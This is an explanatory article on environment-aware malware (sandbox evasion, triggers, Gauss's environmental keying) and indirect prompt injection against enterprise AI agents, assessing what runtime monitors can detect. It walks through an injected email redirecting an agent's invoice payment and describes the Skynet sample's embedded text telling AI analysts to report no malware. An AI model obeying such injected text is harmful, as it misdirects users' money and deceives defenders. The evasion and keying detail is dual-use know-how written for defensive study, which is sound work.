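# Environment-aware malware and prompt injection against enterprise AI agents, and what runtime monitoring can detect

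## Two threats and the places where a monitor can stand

Environment-aware malware is malicious software whose behaviour depends on checks of the machine, network, user or time. In indirect prompt injection, someone other than an AI agent's user places instructions in text the agent will read, such as an email or a web page. The first threat is decades old, and the second arrived when companies began to build language models into office software. In both cases, a defender has to work out what they can learn from watching a live system about an attack whose trigger they cannot see. Even a complete record of a program's first hour on a machine, or of everything an agent did on Monday, may not show what either would do later with a different file.

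### An agent pays an invoice

An AI agent is a language model that calls tools and reads their results in a loop until it has finished a task. A tool is any program the model can call, such as an email search, a web browser or a payment system. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the loop inside Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and an agent for office work can use the same basic loop. Suppose an employee asks such an agent to find the cleaning company's March invoice in their email, check it and pay it.

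1. The agent's software assembles a prompt, the text that the model will read. It contains the developer's instructions, a description of each tool and the employee's request.
2. The model responds with a tool call, here a request to search the mailbox. The software runs the search and appends the result, the tool output, to the prompt. Text by an outsider has now entered: the supplier wrote the email, and anyone who knows the address could have written another that the same search finds.
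3. The software sends the longer prompt back to the model, which asks for the attached invoice. Its text goes into the prompt as well, and an outsider wrote that too.
4. The model asks the accounting system for the purchase order, to compare the amounts. This record is the company's own, though a notes field may hold words that the supplier provided.
5. The model calls the payment tool with an amount and an account number. The money moves, and a confirmation comes back.
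6. The model has nothing left to request. It writes the employee a message about the payment, and the loop ends.

Outside text can arrive even earlier, in the tool descriptions of step 1. Many agents get some of their tools from MCP servers, programs that offer tools through a shared standard called the Model Context Protocol. Whoever runs the server writes the descriptions. According to Bolin, a server can change its list of tools during a conversation. Codex's sandbox, which limits file and network access, covers only Codex's built-in command tool, so tools from MCP servers must enforce their own limits.

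Each new prompt in Codex begins with an exact copy of the previous one, so a sentence that entered with the email at step 2 is still in the prompt when the model chooses an account number at step 5. In a long conversation, Codex eventually replaces the history with a shorter version, part of which is encrypted. A monitor that inspects only the later prompts may then find no readable copy of the sentence, even if it still influences the model.

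### Instructions from someone who is not the user

*Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, 2023) introduced indirect prompt injection, in which the attacker plants text in something the system will retrieve, such as a web page, an email, a document or a code repository. Researchers had mostly assumed until then that the attacker was the user, who would talk a model out of its restrictions or coax it into revealing its hidden instructions. Such a user has an account, and the suspicious text is in the request itself. In an indirect injection, the attacker needs no access to the system, and the user is a victim whose request is innocent. The paper showed that text on a web page, invisible to human visitors, could affect the Bing chat assistant when it read the page in the browser's sidebar. EchoLeak, which used an email to give instructions to an enterprise assistant,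 was also an indirect prompt injection.

In one borderline case, a user copies a passage from an attacker's website and pastes it into a chatbot, unaware that it contains an instruction. Greshake and colleagues count this as an injection. That seems right for a defender, since it matters who wrote the instruction, not who pasted it.

David C (2025), in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, compares prompt injection with SQL injection, an older attack in which a visitor types a command into a web form and the database executes it. Developers can stop SQL injection by passing the visitor's words to the database separately, so that it never interprets them as a command. A language model has no equivalent separation. It predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) from all the text so far, whoever wrote it. Labelling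 some of the text as data can make an attack harder, but nothing in the model enforces the labels. David C calls the model an "inherently confusable deputy", meaning that an outsider can trick it into using privileges the outsider lacks. He thinks it quite possible that developers will never fully close this gap, and advises them to limit what a model can do if an attack succeeds.

*A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) describes the same fault in terms of authority. An agent should rank its developer above the company that operates it, the operator above the user, and all of them above its environment. Most implementations feed tool output back into the model's planning as if it came from a source with more authority than the environment.

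Prompt injection is hard to block because ordinary documents also contain instructions. An invoice, for example, may contain instructions to pay within thirty days, quote a reference and use a particular account. An injected sentence that directs the money to another account looks much like these, and a filter that blocked every instruction would also block legitimate invoices.

### One run shows one branch

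Malware that waits for the right conditions is much older than AI agents. *Automatically Identifying Trigger-based Behavior in Malware* (Brumley, Hartwig et al., 2007) gives the examples of a worm that attacks on particular dates and a keylogger that records keystrokes only on particular websites. Some malware checks whether it is being analysed. *Virtualization/Sandbox Evasion* (2019), an entry in MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attack techniques, covers programs that hide their main functions if they find signs of a virtual machine or an analysis sandbox, which is an isolated machine where an analyst runs a suspect program and records what it does.

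In each case, the program's behaviour *b* depends on both the program *p* and its environment *e*, or *b* = *f*(*p*, *e*). A single run shows only how the program behaves in one environment.

Suppose a program erases files only when three conditions hold: the computer is on a certain company's network, it has accounting software, and the date is later than 1 June. These conditions define eight possible environments, and the program erases files in only one. An analyst who runs it in May, on a clean virtual machine outside the company, tests the environment where none of the conditions hold. He can accurately report that the program behaved harmlessly, but he hasn't observed it in the other seven environments. Running it again on the same machine that afternoon would only repeat the test. With ten such conditions, there would be 1,024 environments.

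*Exploring Multiple Execution Paths for Malware Analysis* (Moser, Kruegel and Kirda, 2007) measured how often real malware branches in this way. The system tracked what each program read from its surroundings, such as the clock, files and network replies. Whenever a program based a decision on that data, the system saved the program's state, let it continue, and later returned to force the other branch. Of 308 samples, 172 made at least one such decision. For 151 of those, the additional branches let analysts observe over 10% more code. The Kriz virus, for instance, only copied itself into a system folder on its first run, and did harm only if it found a file left there by an earlier run.

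Malware can behave differently from one run to the next for reasons other than concealment. Many samples only check whether another copy of themselves is already running. Botacin, in *Fuzzing and Symbolic Execution for Multipath Malware Tracing*, adds other causes, including badly written code that fails at random and downloaders that fetch a different payload at every request. A difference between two runs is therefore weak evidence that a program is hiding anything.

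*When Malware Changed Its Mind* (Avllazagaj, Zhu and colleagues, 2021) examined how much the environment matters outside the laboratory, using 7.6 million recordings of programs on 5.4 million real Windows computers. The number of actions that the same program performed varied six times as much between computers for malware as for benign software. A single recording was inconclusive, but the file names seen on three computers covered, on average, 90% of a program's executions. This is encouraging for common malware but provides little evidence about targeted malware. Every program in the data had run on at least ten machines, which excludes any built for a single victim.

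Malware can also make its behavior depend on chance. The MITRE ATT&CK entry includes Mini Shai-Hulud, whose file-erasing routine runs with a probability of one in six, even on a machine that fits its intended target. An analyst who reproduced that target exactly and ran the program ten times would still have a (5/6)¹⁰, or about 16%, chance of seeing no erasure.

Like a malicious program, injected text has effects that depend on its environment, which here consists of the user's request, the agent's tools and memory, and the model. An email meant to redirect a payment will fail to do so if the agent has no payment tool or nobody asks about invoices that week, and the attacker does not have to write any code to check for these conditions. Chance also matters, because the model samples each response from a range of possible ones. In one respect, injected text is harder to test than a program,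 because a language model has no single line of code that determines whether it follows an email's instructions. Moser and his co-authors could find the instruction where a program branched and force it to take the other branch. SANDWORM_MODE, a worm that checks its surroundings and instructs coding assistants, combines the two threats.

A monitor on the live system has a large advantage over an analyst because it already runs in the environment the malware targets and does not have to guess the trigger. However, it can observe the harmful branch only as that branch runs. The malware's environment checks sometimes give an earlier warning. MITRE ATT&CK recommends looking for programs that query a machine for signs of virtualization and then pause, though inventory software may well make similar queries for legitimate reasons.

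### Six observation points

An observation point is a place where a monitor can record. An agent and the computer it runs on offer six of them.

| Observation point | What a monitor records there | What the record lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Host | Processes, file access and connections on the computer | The request or text behind an action; anything that happens on another company's servers |
| Network | Addresses contacted, times and volumes; contents only where the operator can decrypt them | The purpose of the traffic, and actions that stay on one machine |
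| Tool gateway (a program through which the agent's tool calls pass) | Each call with its details, and each result | Actions that bypass the gateway, such as those of a script the agent has started |
| Model input | The full prompt: instructions, request, tool descriptions and tool outputs | What the model will do with the text |
| Model activations (the numbers a model computes internally as it reads) | Traces of how the model is processing the text | A plain meaning, and the action's outcome in the world |
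| Audit log | An ordered history of model calls, tool calls and memory use | Whatever the developers did not choose to log |

In the invoice example, an injected sentence makes the agent pay a stranger. On the host, an endpoint sensor (software that records activity on a computer and raises alerts) records the agent's program behaving as usual. The network record shows a connection to the company's regular payment service and, if the operator can decrypt the traffic, a reply reporting success. *Towards an Agent Operating System* (2026) points out that such a reply, though treated as a sign of health in ordinary web services, is no evidence that an agent acted correctly. The wrong account number, which is the most useful fact, appears at the tool gateway, where a rule that compared it with the supplier's file could stop the payment. The model input contains the sentence that caused the change,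 but a monitor there has to assess it before anyone knows whether the model will follow it.

*AgentSight* (2025) describes a gap between monitoring an agent's intent and monitoring its actions. Tools that trace an agent's prompts and calls miss what happens once the agent starts a separate process. Tools that record operating-system activity capture that process but lack the context to distinguish a harmless task from a malicious one.

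Many companies can't monitor activations because they rent their models, and an activation monitor would have to run where the model runs. Codex, for example, sends text to a provider and gets back text, a readable summary of the model's reasoning, and an encrypted copy of the reasoning that only the provider can decrypt.

Chu makes the stronger claim that a defence at one layer of an agent has no power to detect an attack at another. The proof assumes that the defence reads data only from its own layer and that the attack changes nothing there, so the conclusion follows almost by definition. Real attacks can affect more than one layer. The injected sentence enters as text but leads to a payment, which a monitor at the gateway can catch without having read the sentence. The argument does show that a monitor can't find an attack in data the attack never alters, so it is useful to ask which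 records each attack must change to succeed.

### Before, during and after

Examination before use, such as a sandbox run, a scan of an email before delivery or a review of a tool's description, takes place before anyone is harmed, but in a substitute for the real environment. *Behavior-Centric Malware Classification with Fine-Grained Malicious Logic Localization* (2026) still lists short sandbox sessions among the reasons analysts may never observe behaviour that needs particular conditions.

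In detection during use, a monitor watches the real task and must catch an attack before the harmful action. The recordings that Avllazagaj and colleagues studied came from such a monitor, an antivirus component that followed programs on customers' machines and could stop those it classified as malicious. All the malware in their data had already passed the scanner that inspects files before they run. In the invoice case, the last chance to stop the payment is between the payment call and the transfer. An alarm after the transfer only helps to reconstruct what happened.

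The audit log is the main source for reconstructing what happened afterwards. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026) describes a log that typically holds every model call, every tool call, every read or write of the agent's memory, and links from each action to its cause. *AI Runtime Infrastructure* (2026) objects that tools built on such logs are inherently retrospective and do not affect the agent while it works. People mostly use them that way, but a second program could read the log as it grows. David C recommends watching for failed tool calls in particular, because an attacker will probably need several attempts before one succeeds.

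Delay makes reconstruction harder. An agent can store an injected instruction in its long-term memory and act on it weeks later, in an unrelated task. Chu notes that no single session then contains evidence of both events, so an investigator must have kept the older record and be able to connect the two. Shorter delays occur within one task. *Towards an Agent Operating System* describes an agent that reads an outdated memory at step 3, which causes a failure at step 18.

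At any of these times, a detector can make two kinds of error. It can flag something harmless, such as a genuine invoice, which is a false positive, or it can miss an attack. The false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of harmless items that the detector flags, and the detection rate is the share of attacks that it catches. Most detectors produce a score, and the operator chooses the threshold above which the detector raises an alarm. A lower threshold catches more attacks but also flags more harmless items, so a detection rate means little without the corresponding FPR. Detection rates are commonly reported at 1% FPR.

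A 1% false positive rate (FPR) can produce mostly false alarms when attacks are rare. Suppose a company receives 10,000 messages a day, ten of them attacks, and its detector catches 90% of attacks at 1% FPR. It will flag nine attacks and about a hundred harmless messages, so roughly one alarm in twelve is real. The chance of a false alarm also depends on how much activity counts as one observation. *Towards an Agent Operating System* notes that nobody has settled whether the unit of observation for an agent should be a single model call or a whole task. If a detector with 1% FPR examines every tool output, and a harmless task produces a hundred of them, the chance of at least one false alarm during the task is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%, assuming independent errors.

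## Malware that behaves differently in an analysis sandbox

Analysts first used sandboxes in the laboratory to study particular programs. Security companies now also use them to screen files automatically. A system runs each unknown file in a sandbox, records what it does and blocks it if the record looks malicious. *Malware Dynamic Analysis Evasion Techniques* (Afianian, Niksefat et al., 2018) cites a McAfee figure of more than 600,000 new samples a day. At five minutes per sample, running them all would occupy about 2,100 machines around the clock. Sandboxes therefore run each file only briefly, and a malicious program that does nothing harmful in that time is likely to pass.

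### What the malware looks for

Most sandboxes are virtual machines. A program called a hypervisor divides one physical computer into several simulated ones, so analysts can examine many files side by side without a separate computer for each. The simulation leaves traces, such as driver files, entries in the Windows registry, and network adapters whose addresses begin with the hypervisor maker's prefix. A sandbox may also have less memory or fewer processors than an office computer. The security company Positive Technologies describes a remote-access tool, RogueRobin, that required more than one processor core and about 2.9 gigabytes of memory. Another, GravityRAT, tried to read the processor's temperature, on the assumption that only a physical machine would return one.

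A sandbox also has nobody at the keyboard. Some malware waits for mouse clicks or measures how long the computer has been idle, and Afianian and his co-authors mention a malicious document that did nothing until the reader scrolled to its second page. Operators can simulate a user, but malware can test the simulation. *Picus Red Report 2026 Finds 38% Drop in Ransomware Attacks*, a Cyber Magazine article that carries an announcement by the security company Picus, describes how the malware LummaC2 calculates the angles of mouse movements and stays inactive if the cursor moves too perfectly.

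Malware can detect that it is being recorded, because recording software slows programs down. It can time a short operation and compare the result with the time a normal computer needs. *Longitudinal Study of the Prevalence of Malware Evasive Techniques* (Maffia, Nisi and colleagues, 2021) measured this slowdown for its own recording tool on 1,000 malware samples. On average, the samples took 115% longer to reach the same network connection.

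Malware may also look for analysis tools, such as debuggers, which let an analyst pause a program and inspect it step by step, or programs that record network traffic. Checks for debuggers mainly obstruct manual analysis, while checks for virtual machines and absent users mainly obstruct automatic sandboxes.

If malware finds signs of a sandbox, it often just exits, as some versions of CozyCar do according to MITRE ATT&CK. Raspberry Robin has both a real and a fake payload, and delivers the real one only if it finds no virtual machine. This can be worse for a defender than malware that exits, since the sandbox may produce a detailed report about the wrong payload. According to MITRE ATT&CK, preventive controls cannot easily stop these checks because the checks use ordinary operating system features.

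### Waiting works without detecting anything

Afianian and colleagues divide evasion tactics into those that depend on detecting something about the machine and those that don't. The first group includes the checks for virtual machines, users and analysis tools, as well as checks for the intended victim. Stuxnet, for example, looked for a specific industrial control system and stayed dormant everywhere else. Gauss went further by using environmental keying, which makes the payload unreadable on any machine other than the target.

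Malware can outlast a sandbox session by stalling, without having to detect the sandbox. A variant of the Khelios botnet slept for ten minutes, which is longer than many sandbox sessions. SANDWORM_MODE, a worm from 2026, also used delays. Sandbox operators responded by speeding up the clock, so that a ten-minute sleep ended almost at once. Some malware then replaced sleeping with pointless work. A spyware program called Rombertik wrote about 960 million bytes of random data to memory, which kept it visibly active and overwhelmed tools that tried to log every write. Speeding up the clock also kept some malware inactive, because it waited a fixed period for human activity and the period ended before any occurred.

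The survey also classes triggers, such as a date or a command sent over the network, as independent of detection. The boundary is less clear here, because a program that waits for a date is checking its environment just as one that waits for a particular victim is. The distinction is still useful to people who build sandboxes, because a sandbox indistinguishable from an office computer would defeat checks for virtual machines but would have no effect on a program that sleeps until tomorrow.

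### When ordinary servers became virtual machines

For years, a virtual machine was a fairly good sign that someone was analysing the malware, because few victims used one. Companies then moved many of their servers onto virtual machines, so ransomware that did not run on them would now miss some of a company's most valuable computers.

Maffia and colleagues offer this as the probable reason for the decline they measured in checks for virtual machines between 2016 and 2020, a period when checks for debuggers became more common. One virtual machine check, which looks for a hypervisor maker's prefix in the network adapter's address, was the most common evasive technique in 2016 and 2017, fell to eighth place in 2018 and had left the top twenty by 2020. Their explanation is plausible, but the data show only what the programs did. A simpler explanation for the decline of the address check is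 that it may have stopped finding sandboxes, because operators can easily change a virtual adapter's address.

Malware is less likely than it was in 2010 to treat a computer as a sandbox just because it is a virtual machine. But a sandbox can still look like a computer nobody uses if it has a tiny disk, no documents and a motionless cursor.

### How common evasion is

Maffia and colleagues had to keep malware running after its first check to count its evasive techniques. A program that exits when it detects a sandbox never performs its later checks, so simply recording its behaviour would undercount them. Their tool recognises 53 published techniques and falsifies the results of 17, including those that would have exposed the tool or its virtual machine. For instance, when a program checks the processor for signs of a hypervisor, the tool changes the result to show that none is present.

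The study covered 183,340 Windows programs, each run for five minutes. They included 20,000 malware samples for each year from 2016 to 2020, a large set of recent malware families, malware from groups that run long campaigns against chosen targets, and 9,871 benign programs as a control. The percentages below refer to the programs that started successfully.

| Programs | Number that started | Share using at least one evasive technique |
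|---|---|---|
| Malware from 2016 | 17,094 | 32.0% |
| Malware from 2017 | 18,367 | 32.0% |
| Malware from 2018 | 18,852 | 29.8% |
| Malware from 2019 | 17,173 | 35.8% |
| Malware from 2020 | 18,306 | 40.4% |
| Recent families, December 2020 to January 2021 | 59,468 | 42.1% |
| Malware from targeted campaigns | 3,601 | 29.6% |
| Benign programs | 4,905 | 8.4% |

The 40% figure includes techniques that don't check the environment, so it isn't the share of malware that behaves differently in a sandbox. The most common one in the yearly samples erases part of the program's own description from memory, which hinders an investigator who examines the memory later. The figure also leaves out the four techniques that the tool detected most often: reading the time since the computer started, querying the processor for a hypervisor, reading the cursor's position and counting the processors.

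The reason for leaving them out comes from a separate experiment, which is the study's most direct evidence about changed behaviour. The researchers chose 10,000 samples that used one of the ten most common techniques and ran each twice. In one run the tool hid the sandbox from the check, and in the other it let the check succeed or gave it false evidence of analysis. For the four most common techniques, about 92% of samples behaved the same both times, so the programs mostly ran these checks for ordinary reasons. Benign software reads the cursor's position to place a menu, for example, and counts processors to divide up its work. With the three debugger checks in the experiment, only 4% of samples behaved the same. For the checks of disk space and memory, the figures were 33% and 26%.

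Most of the change after a debugger check seems to be a real response to the check rather than chance variation between runs. If chance had been a major cause, the four harmless techniques would also have shown many differences, but they showed only about 8%.

Based on the 2020 figures, a monitor that raised an alarm at any evasive technique counted here would detect 40.4% of malicious programs, with a false positive rate of 8.4%. Among 10,000 programs, ten of them malicious, it would flag about four malicious programs and 840 harmless ones. The false positive rate is a rough estimate because half of the benign programs failed to start, usually because they lacked files that a proper installation would have supplied. Including the four excluded techniques would make the alarm almost useless, since two of them occurred in over half of the samples in every group, including the benign programs.

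The checks are more useful as an early warning that prompts a closer look. In 47% of the malware, the first evasive technique came in the first tenth of the run. For nearly three-quarters of the malware, only about 10% of the actions with effects outside the program, such as writing files or opening connections, came before the first technique, and 77% came after the last. A monitor that detected the checks would often have some time before most of the damage. Still, 11% of the malware used evasive techniques in the last tenth of its run, as did 17% of the malware from targeted campaigns, so watching only the start of a program isn't enough.

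A second long-term study, *A Systematical and longitudinal study of evasive behaviors in windows malware* (Galloro, Polino and colleagues, 2022), also found modest growth in evasive malware. It looked for 92 evasion techniques in 45,375 samples from 2010 to 2019. It reports a "slight increase" of 12% in the prevalence of evasive samples over the decade, and a much larger shift in which techniques the malware used.

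Earlier estimates of the share of malware samples that use evasive techniques ranged from 0.03% to 81.4%, according to Maffia and colleagues. Much of this variation comes from which techniques each study counted. The lowest figure, from 901,294 samples, covered only techniques tailored to one sandbox. The highest, from just 883 samples, covered techniques against virtual machines in general.

Positive Technologies studied 36 malware families that at least 23 groups had used in targeted attacks between 2010 and the first half of 2020. *Sandbox evasion malware used for cyber espionage, new study shows* (Knowles, 2021) reports that all 36 could detect and evade sandboxes, so the collection can't show how common evasion is, only which checks these groups preferred. A quarter of the malware queried Windows' built-in management service, often for hardware details, 19% examined the list of running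 processes, and 14% read registry values. Most of the malware (69%) was used for espionage, where an attacker wants to stay unnoticed for months. In Maffia and colleagues' data, however, malware from targeted campaigns used evasive techniques less often than ordinary malware from 2020.

The newest figures come from a vendor, Picus, and are harder to assess. Picus analysed over 1.1 million malicious files from 2025 and ranked virtualization and sandbox evasion fourth among all MITRE ATT&CK techniques. According to Fixed Intel, a website that summarises the report, the technique had been missing from the top ranks for two years and appeared in 20% of samples. The website gives the total number of samples as 221,054, but that is about a fifth of 1.1 million, so it is probably the number that used the technique.

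This rise could be consistent with the decline Maffia and colleagues found. Security Boulevard's *80% of Att&Ck Mitre Techniques Now Dedicated to Evasion and Persistence* (2026) quotes Picus as attributing the rise to checks of timing and user behaviour as well as system traces, so the category can grow while checks for virtual machines become rarer. The jump from outside the top ranks to fourth place could also reflect a change in how Picus collects or classifies its samples. Neither academic study covers malware from after January 2021, so there is little independent evidence to compare with Picus's ranking.

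### Making the sandbox more convincing

The most obvious response is to make the sandbox look like a computer in use. In *SoK*, a review of 84 papers that used sandboxes, Alrawi, Yong Wong and colleagues recommend adding signs of wear such as documents, images and browsing history. They tested their guidelines on 1,471 malware samples from eight families. A sandbox that followed the guidelines recorded 1.6 to 11.3 times as much activity as one that did not, and a program that sorted the samples into families became about 25% more accurate.

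These are large gains for what is mostly configuration work, though recording more activity doesn't necessarily mean catching more malware. Even in the improved sandbox, some samples did not run, either because they failed or by design. The review concludes that no single setup works for every purpose. Operators also have to keep updating the sandbox, because they can only hide the traces they know about. A malware author who finds a new trace has an advantage until someone discovers the malware's check for it and makes the sandbox return a false answer.

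Bare-metal sandboxes avoid many of these traces by running the malware on physical computers without a hypervisor. They are expensive at scale because each machine can examine only one file at a time, and recording a program from outside is harder without a hypervisor. A bare-metal machine may also lack convincing signs of a user, and its sessions must eventually end. Afianian and his co-authors conclude that hiding the sandbox, whether virtual or physical, can only be effective against tactics that depend on detecting it.

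The opposite approach is to make real computers look like sandboxes. *Malware Dynamic Analysis Evasion Techniques* suggested researching this, and *Evasive Windows Malware* (2020) developed a version that changes what Windows reports, so that programs find traces of analysis tools on an ordinary machine. Evasive malware should then avoid running its malicious code. The paper proposes this to limit the spread of an infection, not to replace detection. If many companies adopted it, malware would probably start ignoring the false traces, just as virtual machines stopped being a reliable sign of analysis once companies used them everywhere.

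### Comparing runs in several environments

An analyst can also detect environment-aware malware by running the same program in several sandboxes, for example a virtual machine and a physical one, and comparing the recordings. If the program steals files on one machine and exits quietly on the other, the difference is suspicious. It can also help the analyst find the check responsible and hide the trace of the sandbox that the check looks for.

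Maffia and colleagues describe an early use of this method from 2008, when Chen and others ran 6,900 malicious programs with and without analysis tools. Around 40% did less harm when the tools were present. Debuggers had this effect on 39% of the programs, while a virtual machine alone affected 4%. Later research also found that debugger checks are the more common kind.

Comparing each sample's behavior across several environments requires more machines. Analyzing McAfee's daily samples in four environments would take about 8,300 machines, compared with 2,100 for one. The comparison also raises false alarms, because programs often behave differently on different machines for reasons unrelated to evasion.

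Comparing a program's behavior across environments can reveal a trigger condition only if the condition holds in some of them but not all. Suppose a program attacks only on the one in a hundred machines that meet some condition, and an analyst sets up four machines at random. The chance that at least one of them meets the condition is 1 − 0.99⁴, or about 4%. Otherwise, all four recordings look equally harmless. They also look equally harmless if the program sleeps past the end of every session. Comparison is therefore good at exposing malware that avoids sandboxes in general, but poor at exposing malware built for one victim.

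### Exploring the branches a program did not take

Moser, Kruegel and Kirda's method returns to a program's decisions and forces the other branch, so an analyst doesn't have to reproduce the right environment. Whatever the malware is waiting for, its code has to contain some decision that leads to the attack. Afianian and his co-authors consider this kind of exploration the most promising response because it could work against both malware that waits and malware that checks its environment.

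The survey acknowledges that path exploration takes a lot of computing power and is still inefficient, since the number of paths multiplies with each decision. Malware authors can also disguise a decision, for example by placing a deliberate bug that passes control to hidden code only under certain conditions. The survey's claim that exploration could defeat every evasive tactic seems too strong, because it also describes malware whose payload is encrypted with a key taken from the victim's machine. An analyst can force such a program down the right branch and still find only encrypted data there.

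### Watching real computers

Recording malware with sensors on users' own computers avoids the need to build a convincing imitation of a real machine. Avllazagaj and colleagues studied such recordings from 2018, which include 1.1 million runs of 2,424 malware samples.

Much of the observed variation in malware's behaviour between computers may have nothing to do with sandboxes. For example, the Ramnit worm created many mutexes (markers that programs use to coordinate their work) on some computers but not on others. It created them when it ran with limited rights on a vulnerable version of Windows 7, because it then tried to exploit a flaw to gain more rights. On other versions, or with an administrator's rights, it skipped this step. A company that analysed Ramnit only in a Windows 7 sandbox might write a detection rule based on the mutexes, and the rule would miss most infected computers.

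The same problem affects attempts to sort malware into families. When the researchers grouped recordings by behaviour, a third of the samples had recordings in more than one group, which an analyst with only one recording per sample would not have noticed.

Some malware changes its behavior over time because it depends on its author's servers. One program stopped downloading its additional files around the second week of April 2018 but continued to act on the computers where it was installed. A sandbox run that May would have recorded milder behavior than earlier victims experienced.

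Repeated runs on real computers also provide a signal that a single sandbox run can't. Benign programs created different files on different machines, but they tended to use the same names when they ran again on the same machine. Malware usually used new names. A sensor that recorded a program's earlier runs could treat new names as a warning sign, but it would miss many samples, because at least a quarter of the malware also kept the same names over time. It would also need at least two runs, and the first may already have done the damage.

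That delay is the main drawback of monitoring real computers, because the malware runs on someone's machine, with their files, until the sensor has recorded enough activity to stop it. The security vendor also needs users who agree to share records of what their programs do, and enough of them to include the rare machines where a trigger is present. For a program aimed at one company, there may be only one recording and nothing to compare it with.

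### A prototype with text for AI analysts

Some analysts now ask a language model to read a suspect program's code and explain what it does, and a few let the model operate analysis tools or run commands. In June 2025, someone anonymously uploaded a malicious program called Skynet to VirusTotal, a public file-scanning service. Check Point Research's *In the Wild* (2025) describes it as probably a component or an experiment, since it sets up resources it never uses and only prints the data it collects. It first checks for signs of a virtual machine in the information the processor returns, disk names, the network adapter's address and several other places. These are mostly the checks that Maffia and colleagues had judged no longer worth countering.

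The program also contains a passage telling any AI model that reads its code to ignore its instructions and report that it found no malware. Check Point tested the passage on two OpenAI models, o3 and GPT-4.1, and both continued their analysis.

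## Gauss: a payload that opens only on its target

Improving a sandbox doesn't help if a program contains code that only the intended victim's computer can decrypt. The best-known example is Gauss, spyware that the security company Kaspersky Lab discovered in the summer of 2012. Kaspersky's analysts could read most of it. *Gauss*, a Q&A on Kaspersky's research site Securelist, describes modules that stole browser passwords and data from customers of several Lebanese banks, and collected details of each computer's configuration. But one module, which its creators had named Godel, carried an encrypted payload, and the analysts could not find out what that payload did.

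Kaspersky's software had reported more than 2,500 machines infected with Gauss since late May 2012, most of them in Lebanon, and the company thought the total was probably in the tens of thousands. The payload travelled on infected USB sticks, so it could pass through many computers without doing anything on them.

### How the module checks a computer

The module relies on a hash function, which turns any text into a short string of fixed length. The same text always gives the same string, but nobody can feasibly work back from the string to the text. Securelist's *The Mystery of the Encrypted Gauss Payload* describes the procedure:

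1. The module lists the folders in the computer's Path setting, where Windows looks for programs. It adds any name in the Program Files folder that begins with a character after "z" in the computer's character table, such as "~" or an Arabic or Hebrew letter.
2. It joins the entries in every possible pair, adds a fixed string to each pair, and hashes the result 10,000 times over.
3. It compares each final hash with a value stored in the module. If no pair matches, it stops.
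4. If a pair matches, it adds a different fixed string to that pair, hashes it again in the same way and makes the decryption key from the result.

The stored value lets the module recognise the right pair, but it contains neither the pair nor the key.

Kaspersky inferred from the unusual first character that the attackers were looking for one very specific program. The encrypted part was large enough to hold a Stuxnet-like attack on industrial equipment, though its size doesn't show what it contains. The analysts tried millions of combinations of known names without success. On 14 August 2012, Kaspersky Lab (2012) publicly asked for help and released the fixed strings, the stored values and the first bytes of the encrypted sections from four samples. That December, Jens Steube, who wrote the password-recovery program hashcat, released a free program that tested guesses on a graphics card.

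Nobody seems to have decrypted the module since. *Use of Cryptography in Malware Obfuscation*, by Asghar, Zhao and colleagues, reported no known decryption as of its September 2023 revision, and there appears to be no later public report of success. The victim or an intelligence service could have decrypted it without saying so publicly.

### A condition that the code does not contain

The idea is much older than Gauss. In *Environmental Key Generation towards Clueless Agents* (1998), Riordan and Schneier considered programs that travel between strangers' computers, whose owners can read everything a program carries, including any key. Their solution, environmental keying, generates the key from facts about the place where the program is meant to run.

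In one harmless example, an inventor wants to search a patent database for "smoke detector with snooze alarm" without revealing her idea to its owner. Her program carries only a hash based on the phrase, and it hashes every five-word sequence in the database to look for a match. The owner can study the program without learning the idea, unless the database already contains the phrase, in which case the idea isn't new.

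In one version of the scheme, the program's author picks a fact *N* about the target, such as the name of a computer on its network, and computes the key *K* = *H*(*N*), where *H* is a hash function. The author encrypts the payload with *K* and stores it in the program along with a check value, *M* = *H*(*K*). On each machine, the program hashes what it finds there to get a candidate key, then checks whether the hash of that key equals *M*. An analyst who has the program knows *M* but can't reverse the hash to get *K* or *N*.

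Riordan and Schneier also foresaw a "directed virus" whose instructions would run only inside one organisation's network. Quarkslab (2012) finds it surprising that attackers waited until Gauss to use the technique. Stuxnet's payload had no such protection, so anyone who captured a sample could study its target and the expensive software flaws it exploited.

Malware more commonly uses an ordinary "if" test, such as "if this computer belongs to company X, erase its files". An analyst can read that condition in the code or force the branch as Moser and his co-authors did. A keyed program instead compares a hash with the stored value. The analyst can force that test too, but the program then decrypts its payload with the wrong key and produces meaningless bytes.

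Hashing the condition would not achieve this without also encrypting the payload. An analyst could skip the test and study a readable payload without learning who the target was.

### What a search costs

The analyst can still guess the condition by computing the hash for each possible value until one matches. The time this takes depends on the number of possible values. According to Securelist's *Hashcat’s GPU-accelerated Gauss encryption cracker* (2012), Steube's program made 489,000 guesses a second on one graphics card. The table shows how long an exhaustive search would take at that speed. Asghar and colleagues supply the estimates for times, internet addresses and login names.

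| Condition | Possible values | Time to try them all |
|---|---|---|
| One of 4,000 company networks | 4,000 | 0.008 seconds |
| A particular second in a given year | About 2²⁵ | 69 seconds |
| An internet address (IPv4) | 2³² | 2.4 hours |
| A login name made from a US first name and surname | About 2³⁵ | 20 hours |
| A value with 80 unpredictable bits | 2⁸⁰ | 78 billion years |

An analyst guessing the condition would find it, on average, after trying half the possibilities. If there are only a few thousand, the condition gives almost no protection, even though Gauss slows each guess by hashing it 10,000 times. With 2⁸⁰ possibilities, a million graphics cards would need 78,000 years.

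Combining facts multiplies the possibilities. A login name and an internet address together give about 2⁶⁷ combinations, which one card would need nearly ten million years to try. But an analyst who suspects a particular company has far fewer to search. If the company has 256 addresses and 1,000 employees, there are only 256,000 combinations, and the card could try them all in about half a second. Asghar and colleagues point out that, unless the code that searches for the key is itself obfuscated, the analyst can see which facts the malware reads and so knows what kind of value to guess.

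Nobody outside the group that built Gauss knows how many pairs of names an analyst would have to try. A million Path folders and a million program names would make a trillion pairs, which one card could test in about 24 days, so computing speed may not be the main obstacle. The search fails if either list lacks the right name, and a Path folder can include something as specific as a user's login name. Dark Reading's *Crypto Experts Called On To Crack Cyberspy Tool's Encryption* (2012) gives the key's length as 128 bits, so guessing the key directly would take far longer.

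### Why strong obfuscation depends on the environment

Malware often contains encrypted parts, but it usually carries the key as well, so an analyst can decrypt them. Asghar and colleagues examined which uses of cryptography make malware harder to detect. They count a technique as successful if it forces up a detector's false-positive rate, its share of missed attacks, or both.

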